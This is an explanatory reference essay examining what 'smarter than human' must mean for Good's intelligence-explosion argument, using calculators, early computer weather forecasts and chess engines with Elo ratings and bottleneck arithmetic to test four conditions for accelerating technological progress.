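# What "smarter than human" must mean in arguments for a technological singularity

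## The singularity argument and what it asks of "smarter than human"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances ever faster because machines take over the work of improving it. The usual argument for expecting one is that once people build a machine smarter than themselves, it will be better than they are at building machines, so it will build a still smarter one, and so on. This argument depends mostly on what "smarter" means, which writers on the subject often leave vague. For example, a pocket calculator is in one sense smarter than its owner, but calculators have not caused runaway technological progress.

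### Good's inference

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving people far behind and making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

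It is not obvious why a machine that beats people at design should be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, supplied the reason. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can improve on the best that people can do, and so can improve on itself. Written out, the inference runs:

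1. People build a machine that far surpasses them in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses people at that too.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people could design, itself included.
4. The better machine is in the same position, and designs a better one in its turn.

As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good left step 4 implicit. Step 2 follows from step 1, since a machine that is better at everything is better at design. But "smarter than human" usually means something weaker, and on any weaker meaning step 2 needs its own argument.

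Good knew that machines could outdo people in some respects without any explosion. In a line that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* reproduces, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. An earlier essay went further. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, with "only a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store" of memory. They would still transform scientific research, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired. In that case, Good thought, the main hope of an explosive development in science would lie with specially bred men and women. (He considered the ceiling unlikely.)

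The oldest of the three versions also requires the least. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) asked only for a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to put to work designing a better one. That passage does not require the machine to surpass people at everything.

### Three things people call a singularity

The word "singularity" has also been used outside Good's argument. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark contains nothing about thinking machines.

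In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that brought the term into wide use, the science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought this omission decisive because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This might happen, he wrote, if computer hardware became very powerful but nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, so that improvement levelled off. People would probably remember the time as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

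Vinge argued by analogy that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would open a comparable gap. The analogy makes the claim plausible, but it leaves open which abilities made humans faster. Twelve years later, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) named the essential development as creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, which is narrower than intellect alone.

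By then the word "singularity" covered at least three ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first is accelerating change, in which technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The second is an unpredictable future, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. The three ideas support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, someone who extends today's smooth curves to the year 2099 is predicting a future that is unpredictable under the second idea, and is also assuming that smarter machines will not change the curves. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) identifies nine meanings in the literature, with these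 three as the major groupings.

This reference is about acceleration in the arrival of new technology. An intelligence explosion matters here as a possible cause. Unpredictability does not settle whether technology would accelerate, since a machine can baffle people without speeding anything up. Other quantities have also been proposed as the thing that accelerates. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists candidates from different authors that include intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output and the rate of energy flow through physical systems.

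### A faster rate and a rate that keeps rising

Suppose an index of technology stands at 100. Under steady growth, it gains the same number of points every year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year, so the yearly gains in points get bigger. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises. The last column of the table shows steady growth after a single tenfold speed-up.

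| Year | Steady: 10 points a year | Exponential: 10% a year | Faster than exponential: 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on | Steady, sped up tenfold: 100 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 | 400 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 | 600 |
| 7 | 170 | 195 | 980 | 800 |

After one year, the first three are indistinguishable. The sped-up process leads for six years, and the process with the rising rate overtakes it only in the seventh. So a faster rate can look more dramatic than a rising one for years. It may also matter more to the people living through it. Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would pack a decade of human-only progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers. But after the jump, progress no longer accelerates. Good's 1962 essay predicts an "explosive development in science" without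 drawing this distinction. An endnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes a faster rate that a science could reach once and then maintain.

The economist's definition in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reserves "explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself. That excludes both a temporary rise in the growth rate and a rise that settles at a constant rate. This report uses "singularity" more loosely, for a period that may end. Ord thinks it plausible that the growth rate would climb from human speed to machine speed, hold there for a time, and fall as AI approached some limit. If technology at large sped up too, the climb would count as a singularity in this report's sense while it lasted, but not as an explosion in Tadepalli's.

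One version of the argument ends in an infinity, though the argument doesn't require one. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work and computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year there have been infinitely many. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion", treats it as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, and notes that physics forbids it from going on indefinitely. In Ord's analysis, the obstacle is the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, which would have to shrink towards zero even though some steps in building a better machine will always take a while. According to Sandberg, few people, if any, expect the infinity.

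The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, if the second scale is the logarithm of the first. Ord argues that AI capability has no agreed natural scale, so a claim that machine intelligence is "accelerating" may reflect little more than the choice of scale.

### The four tests

A sense of "smarter" can support the singularity argument only if every step of Good's inference holds under that sense. The four tests below are this reference's own breakdown of that requirement. Good, Vinge and Chalmers do not present them as a set.

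- **Comparison:** one can rank machines and people on the quality.
- **Reach:** people can build a machine that exceeds them on it.
- **Consequence:** exceeding people on it speeds up new technology.
- **Feedback:** the faster progress yields machines that speed it up again.

Step 1 needs the comparison test, because "surpass" means nothing without a ranking. Chalmers concedes that the argument takes intelligence to be something real, of which one system can have more than another, and that a critic might deny both points. The ranking also needs a human baseline. Good chose the cleverest individual, but the baseline could also be the average person, a laboratory full of experts, or a person with tools. Whether a machine counts as smarter than human may depend on that choice. In 1993 Vinge guessed that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence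 test. A machine that only beat unaided people at such tests would have added little to what a person with a workstation could already do.

Step 1 also says that people *build* the machine, so the first one must be within reach of people working without superhuman help. Good was optimistic about this. In his 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in his 1965 article he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Chalmers treats the arrival of machines smarter than any human as a premise that needs independent support. The more abilities "smarter" includes, the more safely step 2 follows, but the harder it becomes to build a machine that qualifies.

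Steps 2 and 3 link being smarter to producing better technology, so they need the consequence test. A simple model in Sandberg shows why passing people is not enough. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line and eventually passes it. People may be startled, because they notice differences near their own level more than differences far below it, but the machines have improved at the same pace throughout. The crossing can speed up technology only if the quality being compared is one that invention depends on. Even then, a bottleneck, a step that has not become faster, may hold back the whole process, as when a brilliant chip design has to wait for a factory that can make it.

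Step 4 concerns feedback, and "better" is too weak a word for what it requires. Suppose the first machine raises the pace of research by half of its original level, the machine it helps to build adds a quarter, the next adds an eighth, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but the pace never exceeds twice its original level. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compares the strong form of the claim to nuclear fission, because each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Tadepalli puts a similar threshold in terms of returns. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than the next doubling requires, and slows if it yields less.

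Whether machines clear that threshold may depend on how much of the work they have taken over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop is the fastest because each cycle requires only training a new model, while the production loop requires building new factories. Even if the returns to better software alone were too small to keep progress accelerating, the combined returns to better software and better chips might be large enough.

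## The calculator: far better than people at arithmetic

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers before most people could finish writing them down, and it almost never makes a mistake. If "smarter than human" means better than people at some intellectual activity, we have had smarter-than-human machines for generations. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page critical of the idea, concludes that if superintelligence just means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator has it, and by similar reasoning dogs are superintelligent at catching drug smugglers.

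The calculator is smarter than people at arithmetic, but technology did not take off. So if technology takes off once a machine is smarter than people, "smarter" must mean something else. Few people would dispute that, but it is less clear what the calculator lacks. A common answer is breadth. AI Myths gives this answer, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a machine to outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. The four tests give a more exact answer.

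### Where the calculator fails

The calculator passes the comparison test because anyone can give a machine and a person the same sums and compare their errors and times. The choice of baseline hardly matters, since the calculator beats the average person, the best mental calculator and a roomful of clerks. It also passes the reach test, because people have built calculating machines since the seventeenth century.

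The calculator's advantage at arithmetic has only minor consequences. An engineer designing a pump spends part of the day on sums, and a calculator shortens that part, but it does not produce ideas for a new kind of pump.

The calculator fails the feedback test. Designing a better one takes ideas about circuits, materials and manufacturing, which don't come from skill at arithmetic. An engineer with a calculator may finish designing the next model a little sooner, but that model will hardly speed up the design of the one after it, because the sums already take almost no time.

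### The bottleneck formula

A short formula gives the most that a tool can do when it speeds up only part of the work. Let p be the share of an inventor's time that goes on the part in question, and s the factor by which the tool speeds that part up. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part, plus p/s for the rest. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

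S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about the limits of computers with many processors. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to scientific progress. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast.

Suppose an inventor spends 10 of every 100 days on arithmetic, and a calculator cuts those 10 days to nothing. The same work now takes 90 days, so invention goes 100/90, or about 1.11, times as fast. The table shows the overall speed-up for other cases.

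| Share of the work sped up (p) | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

The top row shows why a more powerful calculator would barely help. An inventor who replaces a calculator ten times faster than a person with one a thousand times faster gains about 1%, and an infinitely fast one adds almost nothing to that. The share of the work a machine does matters far more than its speed. A machine that instantly does 90% of an inventor's work makes invention 10 times faster, and one that instantly does 99% makes it 100 times faster. The limit on this speedup disappears only when every part of the work gets faster.

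People have, in effect, already built the more powerful calculator. According to Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, computer performance has improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in a series of blog posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold in several decades, which was "a big deal" but had not changed the nature of human existence. Economic growth did not speed up in step with computing either. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s, when productivity growth slowed in many countries.

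In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten also offered a simple model of why beating people at one task brings a limited reward. In the model, a right answer is worth more than a wrong one, and the machine's error rate falls steadily towards zero. While people still make fewer errors, nobody gains by using the machine. Once it passes them, the value of the work jumps, then flattens out because there are few errors left to remove. On this model, improving a calculator that already gets every sum right adds no value. But Felten allowed for two exceptions, and both have happened with arithmetic. Doing one task better may make other tasks easier, and people may want more of something once it improves.

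### When arithmetic was the obstacle

Long before computers, scientists used aids to calculation such as logarithm tables, which turned multiplication into addition and saved astronomers a great deal of labour. But weather forecasting is a better test of the calculator argument, because the people who did the calculations recorded how long they took.

In 1950 a team that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann made the first weather forecasts by computer, four in all, using ENIAC at a US Army laboratory. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) reconstructs the work. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Von Neumann estimated that one person calculating by hand would have needed five years to do the same computations. That makes ENIAC roughly 450 times faster than a person if he meant all four forecasts, or 1,800 times faster if he meant just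 one. Two years later, Charney's group made the same prediction in five minutes on a newer computer. When Lynch reran the forecast on a laptop, the main calculation took about 30 milliseconds.

The bottleneck formula would have badly underestimated how much this speed would help. Forecasters in the 1940s worked mainly from hand-drawn charts. If arithmetic took up, say, a tenth of their time, then by the formula a perfect calculator should have made them 11% faster. Instead, fast arithmetic gave them a new method of forecasting, which weather services were using routinely within about five years. The formula missed this because p measures arithmetic's share of the work as people currently do it. Calculating tomorrow's weather by hand would have taken five years, so nobody did it and p didn't include it. *From tubes to GPUs* (2026), a history of weather computing, makes the general point that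 better hardware "made different science possible" as well as making the old science faster.

Faster arithmetic alone could not have made the forecasts possible. The team had first planned to use the full equations of the atmosphere, but those include fast-moving gravity waves, which a computer can follow only in very short time steps. That meant more steps than any available machine could handle. Without any help from ENIAC, Charney worked out a simplified set of equations that left out those waves, so the steps could be much longer.

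Faster arithmetic also exposed a new bottleneck in handling punch cards. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann (1950) report that much of the 24 hours went on reading, sorting and reproducing cards. The four forecasts took about a million multiplications and divisions, and about 100,000 cards. The team thought that practice alone could halve the time, and that a machine with more memory would eliminate the card handling.

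Since then, each further improvement in forecasting has needed far more computing power than the last. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that ten times the computing power improves a three-day forecast by a third of a degree, so a full degree takes a thousand times as much. The paper finds the same pattern in oil exploration. Ten times the computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, but the rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out, so a tenfold increase offset only about three years of decline. Across the five fields in the paper, computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. Computers therefore pass the consequence test in these fields by a wide margin. But exponential growth in computing power produced only steady improvement, and a better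 weather forecast does not help anyone build a better computer.

Engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on old ones, so computers come closer than calculators to passing the feedback test. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) reports that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computing power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Design software cannot have started this large rise in the growth rate, because the rise came before the software. The average also does not show whether the rate kept climbing. If it did not, the episode was a single step up to faster exponential growth, and people were still doing most of the designing.

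### Szabo's objection

In a blog post criticising the idea of a singularity, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that machines have been taking over human thought piece by piece for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic, and later machines took over logical operations, accounting and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. At the start of the twentieth century, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for each one that a person does, and few people mind. Szabo expected the rest of human thought to go the same way, with no single moment at which machines overtake people.

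Szabo expected the process to stay piecemeal because specialised machines would beat a general one in the market, just as specialised workers outproduce people who do everything for themselves. Szabo argued that the theory of machine learning also supports this, since a program that starts with some knowledge of its problem can learn enormously faster than one that starts with none. The success of general-purpose language models has made the market prediction doubtful, but the historical point does not depend on it.

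That point counts heavily against any definition on which the singularity begins on the day machines "pass" people, because machines have passed people at different tasks on many different days. It counts less against the idea that technology will accelerate, because a gradual takeover of tasks need not produce a gradual change in speed. Suppose machines take over an inventor's work a tenth at a time and do each tenth instantly. The calculator may have been one of the early takeovers, which add little speed. By the bottleneck formula, the first makes invention 1.11 times as fast. The ninth doubles its speed, from 5 times the original pace to 10 times, and the tenth removes the limit on speed.

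Szabo could answer that machines will never take over the last tenth of the work, because new kinds of work appear as old ones disappear and growth in any technology eventually levels off. In the comments under the post, however, Szabo predicted that specialised software would one day do more than 99.999% of the intellectual "heavy lifting", leaving people mostly to entertain one another. If that held for invention, and the machines' share took almost no time, the formula would allow a 100,000-fold speed-up. The outcome depends on how fast computers would be improving by then, and Szabo expected the improvement to be slow.

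### Why it has not happened already

Felten ended the second post in the Princeton CITP series with a related challenge to believers in the singularity, who he said must explain why it has not happened already in a way that fits their other claims. He promised to take this up in the next post, then postponed it to answer readers' comments. The series stopped after four posts without returning to it.

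The challenge is that if a machine somewhat better at design would set off an intelligence explosion, then the tools that have helped people design better for decades should have set one off too. Anyone who thinks those tools were too weak needs to explain how strong a tool has to be.

One way to avoid this problem is to say that the singularity has already happened. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* attributes this view to Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who date the event to industrialisation, two centuries ago. That may be a good use of the word, but it refers to a different kind of event, since people still did the inventing then.

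The more usual reply is that people have remained the bottleneck. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* says that progress has been accelerating but has been held back by the basic intelligence of the human brain, which has not changed much for millennia. In terms of the formula, calculators and computers made s enormous while p stayed well below 100%. This explains how machines could outdo people at one task after another without a runaway, and it predicts a different outcome once machines can do the remaining tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* lends this reply some support, judging that a simple lack of research inputs has usually been the main constraint on technological progress.

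François Chollet, an AI researcher whom AI Myths quotes at length, rejects the reply. He thinks people's ability to solve problems lies mostly in their shared tools, not their brains. He argues that these tools have long been improving one another, so the feedback loop is already running, and better brains would affect it no more than earlier inventions did. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally exceptional things. The weather forecasts support his point about tools, since the same scientists could do far more with ENIAC than without it, but they also needed Charney's equations. The IQ evidence covers only the narrow range of human brains, so we can infer little from it about a machine well outside that range.

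Even if people are the bottleneck now, removing them might only expose another, just as mechanising the sums left punch cards as the bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that, once AI does the research, the difficulty of dividing up and coordinating the work could become the limit. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* points to slow physical and institutional processes, including peer review, where revisions can take years. Greater ability, such as better judgment, might get around some of these delays, though a calculator would not gain that judgment by getting faster. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* notes that a machine with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could partly make up for not running them any faster.

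The reply also leaves open which human ability is scarce. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, thinks it is research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Adding researchers is apparently not enough, since Iyer observes that their number has risen for decades while growth stayed constant, because each researcher produced less. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, says the scarce ability is making decisions unlike any the machine has learned to make. In Liang's model, the human effort a task requires either grows in proportion to the task's size or stays constant, with nothing in between. Arithmetic is neither taste nor judgment about new situations. This is harder to say of programs that find new mathematical results by searching through enormous numbers of candidates, since their calculations produce something that looks like invention.

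## The chess engine: far better than people at one game

Chess engines also work by calculating, but choosing a good move looks much more like thinking than adding figures does. They now play better than any person, and they pass the comparison and reach tests as easily as the calculator does.

Chess engines fail the consequence test. In the comments on Ed Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), a reader pointed out that people could now make near-perfect chess players in unlimited numbers, and asked why this was not an explosion. Felten agreed that this was possible but replied that nobody was doing it, because it "would make very little difference in the nature of human existence".

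Chess engines can have a feedback loop too. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. Within hours, it played better than any human. DeepMind later applied the same method to other problems, including finding faster ways to multiply matrices, but skill at chess did not help with those.

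What chess offers is the best-documented case of machines overtaking people, together with a precise scale for measuring the gap.

### From below human to perfect

"Superhuman" is one of several levels of ability. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines these levels and gives dates for most of them in chess.

| Rung | Meaning | Date in chess |
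|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators can't | 1966 |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | 1991 |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally good people | Just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | About 2016 |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Not reached (checkers: 2007) |

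The first two entries in the table compare computers with a master, but the 1991 entry compares a home computer with a strong amateur. The table omits 1997, the date most people remember, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. That score is some way short of always winning. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that comparing the best human with an engine stopped being relevant after 2005, which fits Arbital's date for the superhuman rung.

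Arbital adds another level, "strongly superhuman", for fields with a lot of room above the human level. Arithmetic is one, since a machine can be billions of times faster than a person. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect machine is not superhuman at it. Go turned out to have more room than its masters thought. Arbital quotes a remark that they had estimated they were one or two handicap stones below perfect play, then raised the estimate to three or four after playing DeepMind's AlphaGo.

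### Mixed teams of people and engines

For years after Deep Blue's victory, a person with an engine could beat an engine alone. Kasparov promoted this kind of chess from 1998, and in 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Arbital tentatively dates the end of this period to 2016 and marks the date as needing a citation.

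Correspondence chess gives better evidence. Players have days for each move and may use any engine they like, so if human advice helps at all, it should help there. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes the change after having just won the 32nd world championship. In one earlier game, a standard book recommended castling, and the engines of the time also chose it because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a certain draw, and chose a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

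Then engines began to use neural networks to judge positions, and such chances nearly vanished. In the championship final, Edwards tried a four-step plan to force a black pawn down the board. Completing part of it took 37 moves, and the game ended in a draw. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner, an early champion, had twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

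The remaining difference between the players may be their hardware. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. So in correspondence chess, the slowest form of the game, engines came close to the efficient rung in the early 2020s, some fifteen years after they became superhuman. Edwards still saw some hope for people in slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns.

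### Which rung matters for inventing

A chess game has a winner, so a small advantage in strength can decide the game. Adding more players to the weaker side helps much less. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Inventions, by contrast, add up. A machine that was only as good as a person at inventing could still speed up technology a great deal if it were cheap enough to run a million copies and the copies did not all have the same ideas. Even a machine that was worse than people at inventing may help by taking over part of the work.

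The superhuman rung matters less than its name suggests, because people may still slow the work down. Suppose a machine does in one day what takes an inventor 100 days, but the result is better if a person then spends 10 days reviewing it. The whole job takes 11 days, and by the bottleneck formula, a machine ten times faster would only cut that to 10.1 days. At the efficient rung, the review adds nothing, so people can drop it and human speed no longer limits the work. The first machine then does the job 100 times faster than the inventor, and the second does it 1,000 times faster.

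People might stop being involved while they still have something to contribute. Advice that helps a player with three days to think is useless to one with three seconds, and a company racing its competitors might skip a human review that improved each design slightly but delayed it by 10 days. Chess shows that the gap between the two rungs can last for years, but not how long it would last in a field where delay is a serious disadvantage.

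### What an Elo rating measures

The ladder ranks machines without saying how far apart they are. For that, chess players use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the system predicts:

odds = 10^(D/400)

expected score = odds / (odds + 1)

Here "odds" means the ratio in which the two players are expected to share the points. A rating lead of 100 gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or an expected score of 64%. A lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, or 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating wouldn't change them.

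In December 2026 the highest-rated human was Magnus Carlsen at 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, a free engine released in January, at 3665 in its slowest games. The 861-point gap gives the engine odds of about 142 to 1, so Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 70 and lose the rest. In March, when *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) gave Carlsen's rating as 2840, the odds were about 115 to 1.

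These odds are rough, because engines mostly play engines and Carlsen mostly plays people, so the two sets of ratings are only loosely linked. An engine's rating also depends on the variant of chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant with rearranged pieces and 4093 in another. The gaps between those ratings and Carlsen's would imply odds of 365 or 1,670 to 1, but neither figure would mean much.

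Thinking time gives another measure of the gap. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, from 2020, would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours.

### Felten's argument from diminishing returns

Felten used Elo ratings to dispute Good's claim that machines designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In the second post of the Princeton CITP series, he plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s to 2017. Computing power grew by about 60% a year and the algorithms improved at a similar rate, but this exponential growth produced only a nearly linear rise in ratings.

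Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The pace of progress would depend on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. A designer whose intelligence rose from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 would work only twice as fast, because the logarithm goes from 3 to 6. In symbols, with I for intelligence and T for time:

dI/dT = k log I

The solution grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible given what he knew of complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. He put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

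Thompson and colleagues support the premise about chess. They also find that ratings rise steadily as computing power multiplies, and attribute only 12% of the variation to better algorithms that did not depend on more computing power.

Felten added in his third post that even the straight line would soon end, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves gets through about half of all 50-move games without one, and so scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent. A perfect player would therefore be rated at most about 200 points higher. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggested a ceiling of around 3600. With the best engines at 3400 to 3500 and gaining 50 points a year, he expected progress to flatten within a few years.

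It took longer than that. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained about 48 points a year from February 2018 to April 2022, and about 17 a year from then to January 2026. It has now passed 3600 on that index, which may not match the scale Regan used. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Frederic Friedel predicts that no engine will ever pass 4000, for a reason that "lies in the game".

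Some of the slowdown may come from the rating system. Very strong players draw most of their games, which hides differences between them. The Spectator notes that one engine championship starts games from unbalanced openings to avoid so many draws. Engine testers also count game pairs, in which each engine plays both sides of the same opening. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points on version 15 and won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17 and won four times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points and won just over three times as many. The three Elo gains are nearly equal, but the latest ratio of pairs won to pairs lost is about a quarter of the first.

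### What changes with the scale

Readers objected to Felten's argument within days, saying that Elo is logarithmic, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in something else. Felten agreed about the mathematics and defined a rating called ExpElo, which makes the same predictions as Elo but would have grown exponentially. He still thought Elo was the more natural measure, because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

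Ord came to the opposite view, that Elo ratings are less basic than the "strengths" in an older statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, and Elo ratings are logarithms of those strengths. Measured by strength, chess programs improved exponentially. Ord thinks it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes the improvement better, which seems fair. The officials' choice shows that equal steps in Elo are convenient for sorting players, but not that each step is worth the same.

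The table follows an engine that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same engine improves steadily in the second column and exponentially in the third, and has almost stopped improving in the fourth.

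Ord shows that one feature of growth, reaching infinity by a fixed date, is harder to remove by changing the scale. Suppose some measure of ability, A, would pass every finite number before a fixed date. Its logarithm would too, because log A passes 10 when A passes 10 to the power of 10, passes 100 when A passes 10 to the power of 100, and so on. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't make either reach infinity in finite time.

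This holds only for pairs of measures that Ord calls "similar", meaning that if either grows without limit, so does the other. Expected score is not similar to Elo, because it can't exceed 100%. Ord's example compares the average time a machine runs between failures with its percentage of correct answers. If its error rate fell to zero on a certain date, the time between failures would go to infinity while the percentage reached 100, and nothing impossible would have happened. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations gave an infinity that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

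A narrow measure can also go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing efficiency might not make a machine good at work whose answers are hard to check. He similarly warns about measures based on how long a task an AI system can complete.

None of this rescues Good from Felten, because Felten's model has no infinity on either scale. The important choice is which measure of ability sets the pace of the next round of design. A rough calculation from Felten's own figures shows how much depends on it. Computing power took about five years to grow tenfold, and in that time engines gained about 250 points, which multiplies the odds by about 4. So the odds grew roughly as computing power raised to the power of 0.6. If the pace of machine design followed intelligence in the same way, then:

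dI/dT = k I^0.6

The solution grows like T^2.5, so after ten times as long, intelligence would be about 300 times as high, compared with a little over ten times in Felten's version. This is still slower than exponential. An explosion needs the growth rate to rise as a power of intelligence above 1, and counting better algorithms as a further input would roughly halve the power here. Chess therefore suggests diminishing returns on both scales, though much milder on one than on the other, and no chess result can show which scale machine design would follow.

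### What "twice as smart" can mean

The zero of the chess rating scale is arbitrary, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A player can be called twice as good as an opponent if the odds are 2 to 1 in the player's favor, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% and a lead of 120 points. By this measure, Carlsen is about 7% better than the next two players, who are 12 points behind him, and Stockfish 18 is about 142 times as good as Carlsen. Measured by thinking time, a much older version of Stockfish was already 1,000 times better than the champion.

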